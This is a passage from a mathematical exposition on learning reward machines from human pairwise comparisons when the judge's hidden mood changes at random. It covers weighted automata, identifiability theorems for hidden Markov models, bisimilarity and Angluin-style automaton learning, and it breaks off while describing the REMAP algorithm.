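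In pairwise feedback, two trajectories run, and the judge gives an answer at certain steps. The distribution of each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards at that step. One judgment per pair on total returns fits this definition if feedback comes only at the last step and the internal state includes the running total. The model is a reward machine with random moves when the distribution of the next memory state depends only on the current memory state and the event.

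Since nobody sees the internal states, the learner can't learn the generator by watching it work. Kausik and colleagues prove a lemma that avoids the need to. For each step h, let g_h(τ[h]) be the distribution of the internal state given the states and actions observed so far, τ[h]. If we replace the generator by these distributions, the expected total reward of every policy stays the same:

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_h r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)\Bigr]=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Bigl[\sum_h \mathbb E_{u_h\sim g_h(\tau[h])}\bigl[r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

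The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so we can treat each step separately in the proof. At a given step, we group the possible pasts by their observed part. Within each group, the state and action are the same, so the average reward depends only on the distribution of the current internal state.

The lemma therefore doesn't account for dependence between internal states at different steps. Suppose one judge flips a coin before each step to choose a good or bad mood, and another flips once at the start and keeps that mood throughout. At every step, each judge has a one-half chance of being in a good mood, so any trajectory has the same expected return under both.

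After proving the lemma, Kausik and colleagues assume that g_h is deterministic, meaning that the observed history determines the internal state. Their learning guarantees depend on this assumption, so they don't cover a judge whose internal state changes at random.

### If answers were linear in the return

Suppose the probability of preferring w to v were a straight-line function of the difference in returns:

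$$P(w\succ v)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\bigl(G(w)-G(v)\bigr).$$

This line is tangent to the Bradley–Terry curve where the returns are equal, so it is a good approximation when returns differ by much less than 1. With random memory, G(w) and G(v) vary from one judgment to the next, and the observed share is the average of the formula over all the hidden paths. Because the formula is linear, this average equals the formula evaluated at the expected returns, so the share depends on the memory only through the expected returns.

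Choice probabilities also depend only on expected returns if the averaging over hidden states happens before the person chooses. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) models the reward at each step as an average over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probabilities given the history, and puts the sum of these averages into the Bradley–Terry formula. The hidden states in this model belong to the environment, which gives the agent a noisy observation at each step, so the learner can estimate how the states change without using the comparisons, whereas a judge's mood produces no such observations.

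Expected return can be written as a weighted automaton. Let the row vector α hold the probabilities of the memory states at the start, let the matrix M(e) hold the probabilities of moving between states when event e happens, and let the column vector r(e) hold the reward for e in each state. Then

$$\bar G(e_1\dots e_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha\,M(e_1)\cdots M(e_{i-1})\,r(e_i).$$

The product αM(e₁)⋯M(eᵢ₋₁) is the distribution of the memory state given the events so far, which is what the lemma uses. One extra coordinate holds the running total:

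$$\hat\alpha=(\alpha,\;0),\qquad \hat M(e)=\begin{pmatrix}M(e)&r(e)\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat\eta=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the start vector by one matrix per event and then by the end vector gives the expected return.

### Changing the basis

Now take any invertible matrix Q of the right size and replace the three ingredients by

$$\hat\alpha\,Q^{-1},\qquad Q\,\hat M(e)\,Q^{-1},\qquad Q\,\hat\eta.$$

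In the product for a word, each Q⁻¹ cancels the Q next to it, so every expected return stays the same. This is a change of basis, because it describes the same vectors in different coordinates. Conversely, if two weighted automata give every word the same value and no smaller automaton does so, some change of basis turns one into the other. Kiefer proves this result and traces it to Schützenberger's 1961 work.

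Renaming the memory states is the special case in which Q only permutes the coordinates. With fixed rules, renaming was the only freedom left, and a convention could remove it. Invertible matrices form a continuous family, and most of them do much more than rename states.

Suppose the only event is a step, a, and the judge is in either a good or a bad mood. One judge starts in a good mood, gives 1 for a step in a good mood and 0 in a bad one, and has a 25% chance of changing mood after each step. Another also starts in a good mood and gives 1, but after each step has a 50% chance of becoming permanently disappointed, and then gives 0.5 for every step. The expected rewards for successive steps are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on for both judges, so their expected returns agree at every length. The change of basis between them is

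$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}Q^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with the running total left alone. The second row of Q shows that the second judge's disappointment is equivalent to an even mixture of the first judge's two moods. Linear answers can't distinguish moods that come and go from a disappointment that never lifts.

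### What non-negative probabilities rule out

Most changes of basis produce matrices with negative entries, which can't be probabilities. This rules out many rivals, but not all of them. These four judges have the same expected return at every length:

| Good mood gives | Bad mood gives | Chance of starting in a good mood | Good to bad | Bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
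| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

We can find all the two-mood judges with these expected returns by tracking the expected reward for the next step. It starts at 1, and each step halves its distance from 0.5. It is always an average of the two moods' rewards, so it lies between them. The good mood must therefore give at least 1 and the bad mood at most 0.5.

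Any two amounts that satisfy these conditions will work. From either mood, the expected reward has to move halfway towards 0.5. This keeps it between the two amounts, so some valid probability of changing mood produces it. If the bad mood gave 0.6 and the good mood 1, the expected reward one step after a bad mood would have to be 0.55. That is less than either mood gives, so the chance of returning to a good mood would have to be −0.125.

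If we also knew that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the good mood would have to give exactly 1, but the bad mood could still give anything from 0 to 0.5.

With more memory states, the interval between the two moods becomes a region with flat sides. The region must contain all the possible distributions, and each event must map it into itself. *Quantum learning of classical stochastic processes* (2014) restates a 1963 theorem of this form for hidden Markov models, by which a version with non-negative entries exists exactly when there is a suitable cone with finitely many flat sides. If the region's corners can move while both conditions still hold, there are many valid models.

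Finding a smallest valid model is also harder than finding a smallest weighted automaton. Zubia and Jansen (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* that the usual fast method for reducing weighted automata can introduce negative entries, and that minimising automata with true probabilities is NP-hard. For hidden Markov models, *Algebraic Reduction of Hidden Markov Models* (2022) describes finding a minimal non-negative model as still an open problem, to its authors' knowledge.

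If answers are linear, a judge with fixed rules also has rivals whose memory changes at random. One rival to the key-and-door judge gives nothing for keys and has two moods, in which a door is worth 1.1 or −0.1. The probability of the first mood is 11/12 after the agent picks up a key, and 1/12 at the start or after the agent reaches a door. A door is then worth 1 on average after a key and 0 otherwise, so every expected return matches. The theorem about minimal machines doesn't exclude this rival because it only compares machines with fixed rules.

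### Two moods, infinitely many fixed states

No finite machine with fixed rules has the same expected returns as the judges in the table above, so we can't avoid random memory by switching to one. After t steps, the next step adds 1/2 + (1/2)^(t+1) to the expected return, which is different for every t. No two of the histories ε, a, aa, aaa and so on are therefore equivalent, and each needs its own memory state.

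The states of this infinite machine are the probability distributions over the two moods. The machine is deterministic because each event turns one distribution into exactly one other, but the distributions never repeat.

A weighted automaton needs only three states, two for the moods and one for the running total. Kiefer shows that the smallest possible number of states is the rank of the Hankel matrix, an infinite table with a row for each history x, a column for each continuation y, and the value of the word xy in each cell. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. Here the expected return of t steps is t/2 + 1 − (1/2)^t, so any four rows are linearly dependent. The machine with fixed rules needs a state for each different history, while the weighted automaton can represent a history as a weighted sum of others.

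The infinite machine matters less in practice, because a machine with six states could give the correct expected reward for the first five steps and 0.5 for every later step. Its returns would be at most 1/32 too low, so its predicted choice probabilities would be off by less than one percentage point.

### The coin flip

People who follow the Bradley–Terry formula don't answer linearly. If the hidden path determines the returns before the person chooses, the observed probability is

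$$P(w\succ v)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(w)-G(v))}}\right],$$

with the average outside the curve. This probability depends on how the returns are spread as well as on their averages.

Suppose the first step of a trajectory is worth nothing. One judge values each later step at 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin, while another values each later step at exactly 0.5. Both have the same expected returns. When they compare a two-step trajectory with one of return 0, the first judge prefers the two-step trajectory with probability 0.6155, the average of 0.5 and 0.7311, and the second prefers it with probability 0.6225. Detecting this gap of 0.007 at two standard errors takes about 20,000 comparisons.

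The gap almost disappears when the rewards are small, because the curve is nearly straight for small differences in return. If every reward were a tenth as large, detecting the gap would take about 16 billion comparisons.

Longer trajectories can help. The table includes a third judge, who flips one coin to set the value of every later step to 0 or 1. The table gives the probability that each judge prefers the trajectory to one of return 0.

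| Steps | Always 0.5 | A coin for each step | One coin for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.690 |
| 11 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.750 |

With two steps, the two coin-flipping judges are the same, since each flips only once. With eleven steps, about a dozen judgments are enough to tell the judge with one lasting coin flip from the judge who always gives 0.5. The lasting flip makes the whole trajectory worthless half the time, so this judge never prefers that trajectory more than 75% of the time, however long it is.

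### Repeating the same question

Repeating the same comparison does not reveal the coin if the judge flips a new one each time. In the two-step example, the judge's chance of preferring the trajectory is 0.5 on half the occasions and 0.7311 on the other half, so each answer independently favours the trajectory with probability 0.6155. A judge with a constant chance of 0.6155 would be equally likely to produce any given list of answers, however long. Repetition only makes the estimate of that one probability more precise.

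Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, study the same limit with a large collection of coins, each with its own unknown bias. Flipping every coin t times gives no information about the biases beyond their first t moments (the averages of the bias, its square, and so on up to its t-th power), so one flip per coin reveals only the average bias. If several judgments share one hidden path, more can be recovered. A result in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) implies that three answers per path would be enough to recover two unknown chances and how often each occurs, but the learner has to keep track of which answers share a path. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes a related criticism of reward models that average over hidden influences, because they can't account for an annotator's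 identity persisting from one judgment to the next.

### Changing the question

Comparing every word with ε doesn't reveal randomness either, because a machine with fixed rules can match any such set of probabilities by using each word's log-odds as its return, though it may need infinitely many states. For the judge who flips a coin for each step, the machine would give 0.47 for the second step and 0.43 for the third.

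Comparisons with other trajectories can distinguish the coin-flipping judge from one with a fixed return. Suppose the learner also has a trajectory that is always worth 1. The coin-flipping judge prefers the two-step trajectory to it with probability 0.3845, the average of 0.2689 and 0.5. A fixed return would have to be 0.53 to give this probability but 0.47 to match the comparison with ε, so no fixed return fits both. With about 10,000 judgments of each pair, the difference between the two values is two standard errors.

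Economists face a similar problem when shoppers have different unobserved tastes. In the random coefficients logit model, each shopper has their own randomly drawn weights for a product's characteristics, such as its price, and chooses with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley–Terry model. *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that choice probabilities determine the whole distribution of the weights, even if the characteristics vary only over a small range. Similarly, a learner that could smoothly vary the reference trajectory's return could recover more than the average return.

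The theorem doesn't apply directly to random memory for two reasons. First, a price can change by a small amount, but an event count can only change by whole numbers. Second, the shopper's weights stay the same throughout a choice, as does the mood of the judge who flips one coin, but a memory state can change at every event.

### Fitting a single return

Most reward models ignore the randomness and assign one return to each trajectory. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that if hidden influences affect people's choices, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another option. This ranking can differ from the ranking by expected return.

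Suppose one trajectory has a return of 10 when the judge is in a certain mood, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. A second trajectory always has a return of 0.5. The first has an expected return of 1, twice that of the second, but the judge prefers it to the second only 44% of the time. When the alternative has a return of 0, the judge prefers the first trajectory 55% of the time and the second 62% of the time. The fitted model therefore ranks the second trajectory higher. Kausik and colleagues measure a policy by its expected total reward, so by their standard an agent trained on the fitted model would learn to choose the worse trajectory.

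## When do hidden-Markov-model theorems make random memory recoverable?

With one judgment per pair, the learner can estimate only the average answer over hidden paths. It can recover more if the judge answers several times during one trajectory, because those answers share a path. Suppose the agent repeats the same event, and after every step the judge says whether that step was better than a fixed reference step. If moods last for a while, one yes makes another more likely, and the strength of this correlation depends on how quickly the moods change.

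The answers are then the observations of a hidden Markov model (HMM). Its unobserved Markov chain is the judge's memory, whose current state sets the distribution of each answer. This requires three assumptions. Answering must not change the memory. The probabilities of changing mood and of saying yes in each mood must be the same at every step. Each answer must depend only on the current memory state, so the judge must compare the latest step, not the total so far. If the judge compared totals, the hidden state would have to include the running total, and the number of states would grow with the length of the trajectory.

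### Four moods, two answers

*On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (Blackwell and Koopmans, 1957) studies a chain with four hidden states. The observer sees 0 when the chain is in either of the first two states and 1 when it is in either of the other two. A judge with four moods would fit this description if two moods always led to a no and the other two always led to a yes.

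A transition matrix for four states has 12 free numbers, because each row sums to 1. By Gilbert's count in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, the observations can determine at most eight of them for this chain. The other four can vary without changing the probability of any sequence of answers, as long as no entry of the matrix becomes negative.

Merging does not explain this, because all four states behave differently. Blackwell and Koopmans assumed that the first two states have different chances of moving into that pair, and likewise for the other two. But two states with the same answers can be mixed by the kind of change of basis we saw for expected returns. Later theorems rule this out by requiring every state to have its own distribution of answers.

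### Three answers and the state in the middle

Take three answers in a row and consider the judge's mood at the second one. The mood at the first step can affect the third answer only through the mood in the middle. Once we know the middle mood, the three answers are therefore independent, and the probability of any three answers is a sum over the middle mood i:

$$P(y_1,y_2,y_3)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(i)\,P(y_1\mid i)\,P(y_2\mid i)\,P(y_3\mid i).$$

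For yes-or-no answers, the left side is a 2 × 2 × 2 table of eight numbers. Each term on the right is a simpler table formed by multiplying three lists, one for each answer. The learner knows the sum and wants to recover the individual terms.

If there were only two answers, the table would be an ordinary matrix, and a matrix usually splits into such products in infinitely many ways. Joseph Kruskal proved that a three-way table often splits in only one way. His condition uses the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent (no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others). We put the lists for the first answer into one matrix, with a row for each mood, and do the same for the second and third answers. If the three Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, the split into K terms is unique, apart from the order of the terms and a scaling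 that is fixed because probabilities sum to 1. With two moods and yes-or-no answers, each rank is at most 2 and the sum must be at least 6, so the condition holds only when all three ranks are 2.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) used Kruskal's theorem to show that many models with hidden states, including HMMs, are identifiable for almost all parameter values. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, gave conditions that one can check for a particular model:

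- the learner knows the number of states K,
- the chain is stationary, meaning that each state has the same probability at every step,
- the transition matrix has full rank, so none of its rows is a weighted sum of the others,
- the K answer distributions are linearly independent.

The distribution of three consecutive answers then determines the transition matrix and the answer distributions, up to renaming the hidden states. The proof applies the three-way argument to find the answer distributions. Given the middle state, the distribution of the third answer is an average of these distributions, weighted by that state's row of the transition matrix. Because the answer distributions are linearly independent, only one set of weights produces that average.

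The proof also requires every state to have positive long-run probability. This holds if the judge can get from any mood to any other, but not if one mood is permanent. If disappointment never lifts, the judge is eventually always disappointed, so a stationary record contains no information about the other mood.

Three is also the smallest number of answers that can work, as De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015) note in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*. With two moods and yes-or-no answers, for example, the model has four unknowns, which are the chances of changing mood and of saying yes in each mood. Two answers from a stationary judge supply only two numbers, the share of yeses and the share of pairs that are both yes. Three answers supply two more, the share of triples in which the first and third are yes and the share in which all three are.

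### Recovering two moods by hand

Suppose a judge in a good mood stays in it with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise falls into a bad mood. A judge in a bad mood recovers with probability 0.3, so the transition matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The judge says yes with probability 0.9 in a good mood and 0.3 in a bad one. In the long run, the judge is in a good mood 60% of the time and says yes 66% of the time.

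The learner collects many sets of three answers and makes two tables. N counts the first and third answers, whatever the second was, and M counts only the sets in which the second answer was yes. The rows are for the first answer (yes, then no) and the columns for the third. With unlimited data, the shares are

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}0.4572&0.2028\\0.2028&0.1372\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.356184&0.122616\\0.122616&0.058584\end{pmatrix}.$$

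To see what these numbers contain, let C be the matrix with a row for each middle mood and the chances that the third answer is yes or no. After a good mood, the chance of a yes is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and after a bad mood it is 0.48. The first answer has the same chances, because a stationary two-state chain behaves the same way backwards. Writing W for the diagonal matrix with entries 0.6 and 0.4 and D for the one with entries 0.9 and 0.3, we get

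$$N=C^{\mathsf T}WC,\qquad M=C^{\mathsf T}WDC,\qquad N^{-1}M=C^{-1}DC.$$

The learner does not know C, W or D, but can calculate N⁻¹M. This matrix is D in a different basis, and a change of basis never alters a matrix's eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are the two chances of saying yes. They are the solutions of det(M − λN) = 0, which is

$$0.0216\lambda^2-0.02592\lambda+0.005832=0,\quad\text{or}\quad \lambda^2-1.2\lambda+0.27=0.$$

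The solutions are 0.9 and 0.3. Touron (2018) uses the same method in *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator in seasonal hidden Markov models* to prove a theorem about chains whose probabilities change with the season.

The rest is simple algebra. If p is the share of time in the first mood, then 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.66, so p = 0.6. Now let f be the probability that the judge is in the good mood at one step and the bad mood at the next. In a stationary chain, moves in the opposite direction have the same probability. The chance of two yeses in a row is therefore

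$$0.81(0.6-f)+2\times0.27f+0.09(0.4-f)=0.522-0.36f.$$

The observed share is 0.356184 + 0.122616 = 0.4788, so f = 0.12. The chance of leaving the good mood is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, and the chance of leaving the bad mood is 0.12/0.4 = 0.3.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can also recover the rewards. A 90% chance of yes means that a step in a good mood is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than the reference step, and a 30% chance means a step in a bad mood is worth about 0.85 less. Only the labels of the moods remain undetermined, and the learner can fix them by listing the mood with the higher chance of yes first.

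### More than two moods

The distribution of a yes-or-no answer is a pair (p, 1 − p). Any such pair is a weighted sum of any two different ones, so at most two states can have linearly independent answer distributions. If a judge's three moods have yes-probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the second distribution is the average of the other two, so the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues does not apply.

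The learner can get round this by collecting more information at each step. If the judge can also call two steps equally good or incomparable, there are four possible answers and up to four independent distributions. A second reference step can also work. For example, the first reference might be worth 0, and the agent's step 2.2, 0 and −2.2 in the three moods. Against a second reference worth 1, the probabilities of a yes are then 0.77, 0.27 and 0.04, and the middle one is no longer the average of the other two, which is 0.40. The same judge has to make both comparisons, because two judges would have separate moods.

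The learner can also treat several consecutive answers as one observation. Suppose each of the three moods persists from one answer to the next with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes to either of the others with equal probability. The chances of two yeses in a row, starting from each mood, are 0.702, 0.25 and 0.022. The average of the first and last is 0.362, not 0.25, so the three distributions over pairs of answers are linearly independent. We can now apply Kruskal's condition to five answers, grouped as the first two, the middle one and the last two. Each pair has Kruskal rank 3, and the middle answer has rank 2 because the chance of a yes is different in each mood. The ranks add up to 8, which is exactly the required 2 × 3 + 2.

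This suggests that, if the sequence is long enough, the states need only have different answer distributions. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models* (Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister, 2014) proves this for observations of any kind, including yes-or-no answers. The theorem still assumes that the transition matrix has full rank. It also assumes that the chain is ergodic, which means that the judge can get from any mood to any other and does not cycle through moods with a fixed period. If the chain is also stationary, the distribution of 2K + 1 consecutive answers determines a K-state model up to renaming the states, so five answers are enough for two states and seven for three.

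Real judges may not be stationary. Someone who starts every trajectory in a good mood is an example. The theorem for an arbitrary starting distribution needs

$$T=(2K+1)(K^2-2K+2)+1$$

answers, which is 11 for two states and 36 for three. The second factor is a number of steps after which an ergodic chain with K states can be in any state, wherever it started.

These lengths are sufficient, but shorter ones often work. If the two-mood judge always starts in a good mood, the first answer gives no information about the bad mood. But by the second step the judge is in a bad mood 20% of the time, and the eigenvalue calculation on the second, third and fourth answers again gives 0.9 and 0.3.

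The true model must satisfy the conditions, but the learner doesn't have to assume that rival models do. Alexandrovich and colleagues motivate their weaker condition with financial markets that have calm, intermediate and volatile periods. The distribution of returns in an intermediate period may well be a mixture of the distributions in calm and volatile periods, just as the distribution of answers in the middle mood here is a mixture of those in the other two moods.

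### When two moods answer alike

Suppose the judge has one good mood, G, and two bad moods, B1 and B2, that both say yes 30% of the time. The two judges below differ only in how they move between the bad moods:

| From | First judge: to G, B1, B2 | Second judge: to G, B1, B2 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| B2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

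Either bad mood leads to G with probability 0.3, so moves between B1 and B2 never affect an answer, and both judges produce the same answers as the two-mood judge. Alexandrovich and colleagues give this as the general reason for requiring different answer distributions. They call such a chain lumpable because it remains a Markov chain when B1 and B2 are merged. Losing the distinction between B1 and B2 is harmless, as it is with a split "key held" state. If B1 and B2 had different chances of returning to G, we could not merge them, and the model would have the more serious ambiguity that Blackwell and Koopmans studied.

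The example is also a counterexample to a well-known condition. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) claims that a model is identifiable exactly when a set of rows, one for each state, is linearly independent. A state's row lists the products of every entry of its answer distribution with every entry of its transition row. Summing these products over the answers gives back the transition row, so any full-rank transition matrix satisfies the condition, whatever the answer distributions are. The matrices in the table have full rank, but the model is not identifiable. The proof uses the joint probability of an answer and the next hidden state, which the learner never sees. Zubia and Jansen restate the condition in an appendix.

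Tune and colleagues also conclude that extra observers with the same answer distributions add nothing. This fails for the three moods with yes-probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the judge answers the same question twice within a step, and the two answers are independent given the mood, the chances of a double yes are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The middle one is not the average of the others, so the distributions become linearly independent. (A person who remembers the first answer and repeats it would spoil this.)

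### When the next mood doesn't depend on the current one

A transition matrix without full rank causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the judge's bad mood is two moods, irritated and bored. At each step in a bad mood, a coin flip decides which one it is, and both have the same transition probabilities. An irritated judge says yes 10% of the time and a bored one 50%, so the overall chance of a yes in a bad mood is 30%. The coin flip has no effect on later answers. If the two chances were 20% and 40%, or if there were only one bad mood with a 30% chance, every sequence of answers would have the same probability as before.

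Yes-or-no answers are not to blame. Alexandrovich and colleagues construct such pairs of models for any number of states, with linearly independent answer distributions.

In the extreme case, all rows of the transition matrix are equal, and the judge draws a new mood at every step. If the mood is good 60% of the time, the answers are independent and each is yes with probability 0.66, so a judge without moods could produce the same record. Three answers within each step would be enough for recovery here, because they share a mood.

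If a matrix nearly lacks full rank, recovery is possible but takes a lot of data. In the worked example, the coefficient 0.0216 is the covariance between the first and third answers. Detecting it at two standard errors takes about 430 trajectories with three answers each. If the transition rows were (0.62, 0.38) and (0.57, 0.43), the judge would still be in a good mood 60% of the time, but the covariance would be a hundred times smaller, and detecting it would take about 4.3 million trajectories. Estimating the moods accurately takes even more data. For real-valued observations, De Castro and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of an estimated transition matrix falls in proportion to log N / N, where N is the number of observations, but the constant depends on the model.

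### When the learner assumes too many moods

If the judge has two moods and the learner fits three, many models fit perfectly. One has a third mood that never occurs, and others split the bad mood into irritated and bored, whose chances can be any values that average 30%. More data would not help the learner choose between these models.

As with reward machines, the remedy is to prefer the smallest model. Alexandrovich and colleagues prove that the observations determine the number of states among models that satisfy their conditions. A three-state model that reproduces a two-mood judge's answers must therefore break a condition by having a transition matrix that lacks full rank, a chain that is not ergodic, or two states with the same distribution of answers. Finding any of these in a fitted model is a reason to try fewer states.

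### When the events differ

Real trajectories contain different events, and a reward machine has separate transitions and rewards for each event. The three-answer argument still works around any middle step because it doesn't assume that all steps are alike. However, it labels the moods separately at each step, and the labels may not match from one step to the next.

Suppose the learner finds that the judge's two moods have yes-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 after a key, and 0.6 and 0.2 after the door that follows it. The learner also finds that the 0.9 mood at the key leads to the 0.6 mood at the door with probability 0.8, and that the 0.3 mood leads there with probability 0.3. The answers determine all of this, but not which mood at the door is the same as which mood at the key. If the 0.9 and 0.6 moods are the same, the transition rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and the judge's mood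 usually lasts from the key to the door. If the 0.9 and 0.2 moods are the same, the rows are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3), and the mood usually changes. Both descriptions give every sequence of answers the same probability.

Touron proves that when the probabilities vary in a cycle, as in a model of rainfall over the year, the states at each step can be recovered up to a renaming that can differ from step to step. His theorem assumes that the learner knows the number of states, that every transition matrix is invertible, and that the answer distributions at each step are linearly independent. He also shows that this ambiguity can't be removed without further assumptions, since renaming the states at one step leaves every observable probability unchanged.

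The learner can align the names by making the steps comparable. If a trajectory has keys at two steps, the mood with a 90% chance of yes at the first is the one with a 90% chance at the second. If events rarely repeat, the judge could answer the same question after every event, such as a comparison between two fixed clips, provided that the answer depends on the mood. Researchers who use questionnaires already do something similar. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses, Polytomous Attributes* (Wayman, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) models people who fill in the same questionnaire several times while a hidden state changes. The chances of moving between states can vary with the person and the time, but the chance of each answer in a given state stays the same. The paper proves that the model is identifiable and applies it to a mathematics exam and to reports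 of people's emotions over several days.

### Bisimilarity, the random counterpart of merging

The conditions so far are sufficient, so a model that breaks one may still be identifiable. In October 2026, Zubia and Jansen asked whether an algorithm can decide if any given HMM is identifiable. The algorithm takes the HMM and a description of the alternative models to consider, such as all models with the same number of states. It must decide whether any alternative gives every observation sequence the same probability as the given HMM does, without being equivalent to it.

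Two possible equivalences are renaming and bisimilarity, which extends merging to random memory. Two states can share a group only if they have the same answer distribution and the same total probability of moving into each group. Partition refinement finds the coarsest such grouping, as it did for reward machines, but it compares these distributions and probabilities instead of rewards and single successors. Two models are bisimilar if their starting distributions give the same probability to every group.

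For the judges with moods G, B1 and B2, refinement begins with the groups {G} and {B1, B2}. Both bad moods move to G with probability 0.3 and stay within their group with probability 0.7, so refinement stops there. The two judges in the table are bisimilar to each other and to the two-mood judge.

The judge who can be irritated or bored gives answers with the same distribution as the two-mood judge's, but the two are not bisimilar, because no mood of the two-mood judge says yes 10% or 50% of the time. Zubia and Jansen use another example, in which one model makes a random choice early and the other makes it late. A judge might flip a coin now to decide on the next answer, or flip it when the time comes, and an observer of the answers could not tell which. Merging machines with fixed rules and equal returns always produces the same machine, but merging models with random memory and equal answers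 may not, so merging alone doesn't remove all the ambiguity.

### How hard it is to decide

Zubia and Jansen show that both equivalences have an algorithm whose memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may still take exponential time. Checking whether two given models produce the same answers is easy, by a method like Kiefer's for weighted automata, but searching for a rival model is hard.

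The probability of a sequence of answers is a polynomial in the entries of the model, so a rival is a real solution to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Zubia and Jansen prove that if different entries of the model can share an unknown, finding a rival that is not bisimilar is exactly as hard as deciding whether a general system of this kind has a real solution. If every unknown entry is independent, the search is still NP-hard.

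The same lower bounds hold for deciding identifiability up to renaming, but the best known upper bound is higher. For bisimilarity, the equations can encode the steps of partition refinement. For renaming, the formula must require the rival model to differ from every renaming of the given model. Even deciding whether two known models are renamings of each other is as hard as graph isomorphism, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. It isn't known whether identifiability is harder to decide up to renaming than up to bisimilarity.

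None of these problems gets easier in the worst case when the observations are limited to two symbols, such as yes-or-no answers. But these results concern families of models with many states and awkward constraints. For a judge with two or three hidden states, the conditions of Alexandrovich and colleagues are quick to check.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

The theorems of Gassiat, Alexandrovich, Touron and their colleagues cover sequences of observations in general, and those of Wayman and colleagues cover questionnaires. None is about pairwise preferences, so applying them to judges depends on the three assumptions about how the answers arise.

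The simplest model of pairwise preferences with a hidden state is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each judge permanently belongs to one of several types, and each type has its own returns. This is an HMM whose transition matrix is the identity, which has full rank, so the three-answer argument applies if every type has positive probability. With two types that differ in how likely they are to say yes, three answers from each judge are enough to find those two probabilities and how common each type is. The theorem of Alexandrovich and colleagues excludes this case because judges never change type.

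If each judge answers only once, the learner needs many different pairs. With n trajectories, each of two judge types has n − 1 unknown differences in return, and the types' shares add one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one observable probability. Four trajectories give six probabilities for seven unknowns, so the learner cannot recover the types. Five give ten probabilities for nine unknowns, which doesn't rule out recovery but doesn't prove it either.

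A learner can use the answers to tell a mixture from memory that changes during a trajectory. In a mixture, the judge's type is fixed, so the first answer is as strongly related to the third as to the second. In the worked example, the covariance is 0.0432 between neighbouring answers and 0.0216 between answers two steps apart, because the mood has had more time to change. A learner who fitted a mixture to that judge would get the share of yeses right but would be wrong about how long the moods last.

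## Can an algorithm find the smallest machine from comparisons?

When the memory follows fixed rules, enough comparisons determine the smallest machine, apart from the names of its states. Finding it by trying every machine is impractical, since with ten memory states and two events there are 10²⁰ ways to choose the transitions alone. An algorithm has to choose informative words to compare, or infer what it can from the comparisons it already has.

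### Angluin's table

The classic method for learning an automaton by asking questions is L*, from Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). In a membership query, the learner asks a teacher for the output on a single word, such as whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a word on which the proposal is wrong.

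The learner keeps the answers in a table. Each row is for a prefix, which leads to some memory state, and each column is for a suffix, which may distinguish states. Each entry is the output after the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have the same row, the learner assumes that they lead to the same state. This is Nerode's relation restricted to a finite list of suffixes.

The upper part of the table contains prefixes that stand for states, and the lower part contains each of these prefixes followed by one more event. Before the learner can read a machine off the table, two conditions must hold:

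- The table is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. Otherwise some event leads to a state that the machine doesn't have, and the learner moves that prefix to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after any further event. Otherwise one state would need two different successors for the same event, and the learner adds a suffix that separates the prefixes.

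### Replacing values with variables

Hsiung and colleagues adapt this method to comparisons in an algorithm called REMAP. The teacher says which of two words is better, or that they are equal. The learner no longer has an output to write in the table, so it writes a variable, and proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each new word in the table its own variable and sorts the words by asking the teacher to compare them.
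2. Whenever the teacher calls two words equal, it merges their variables.
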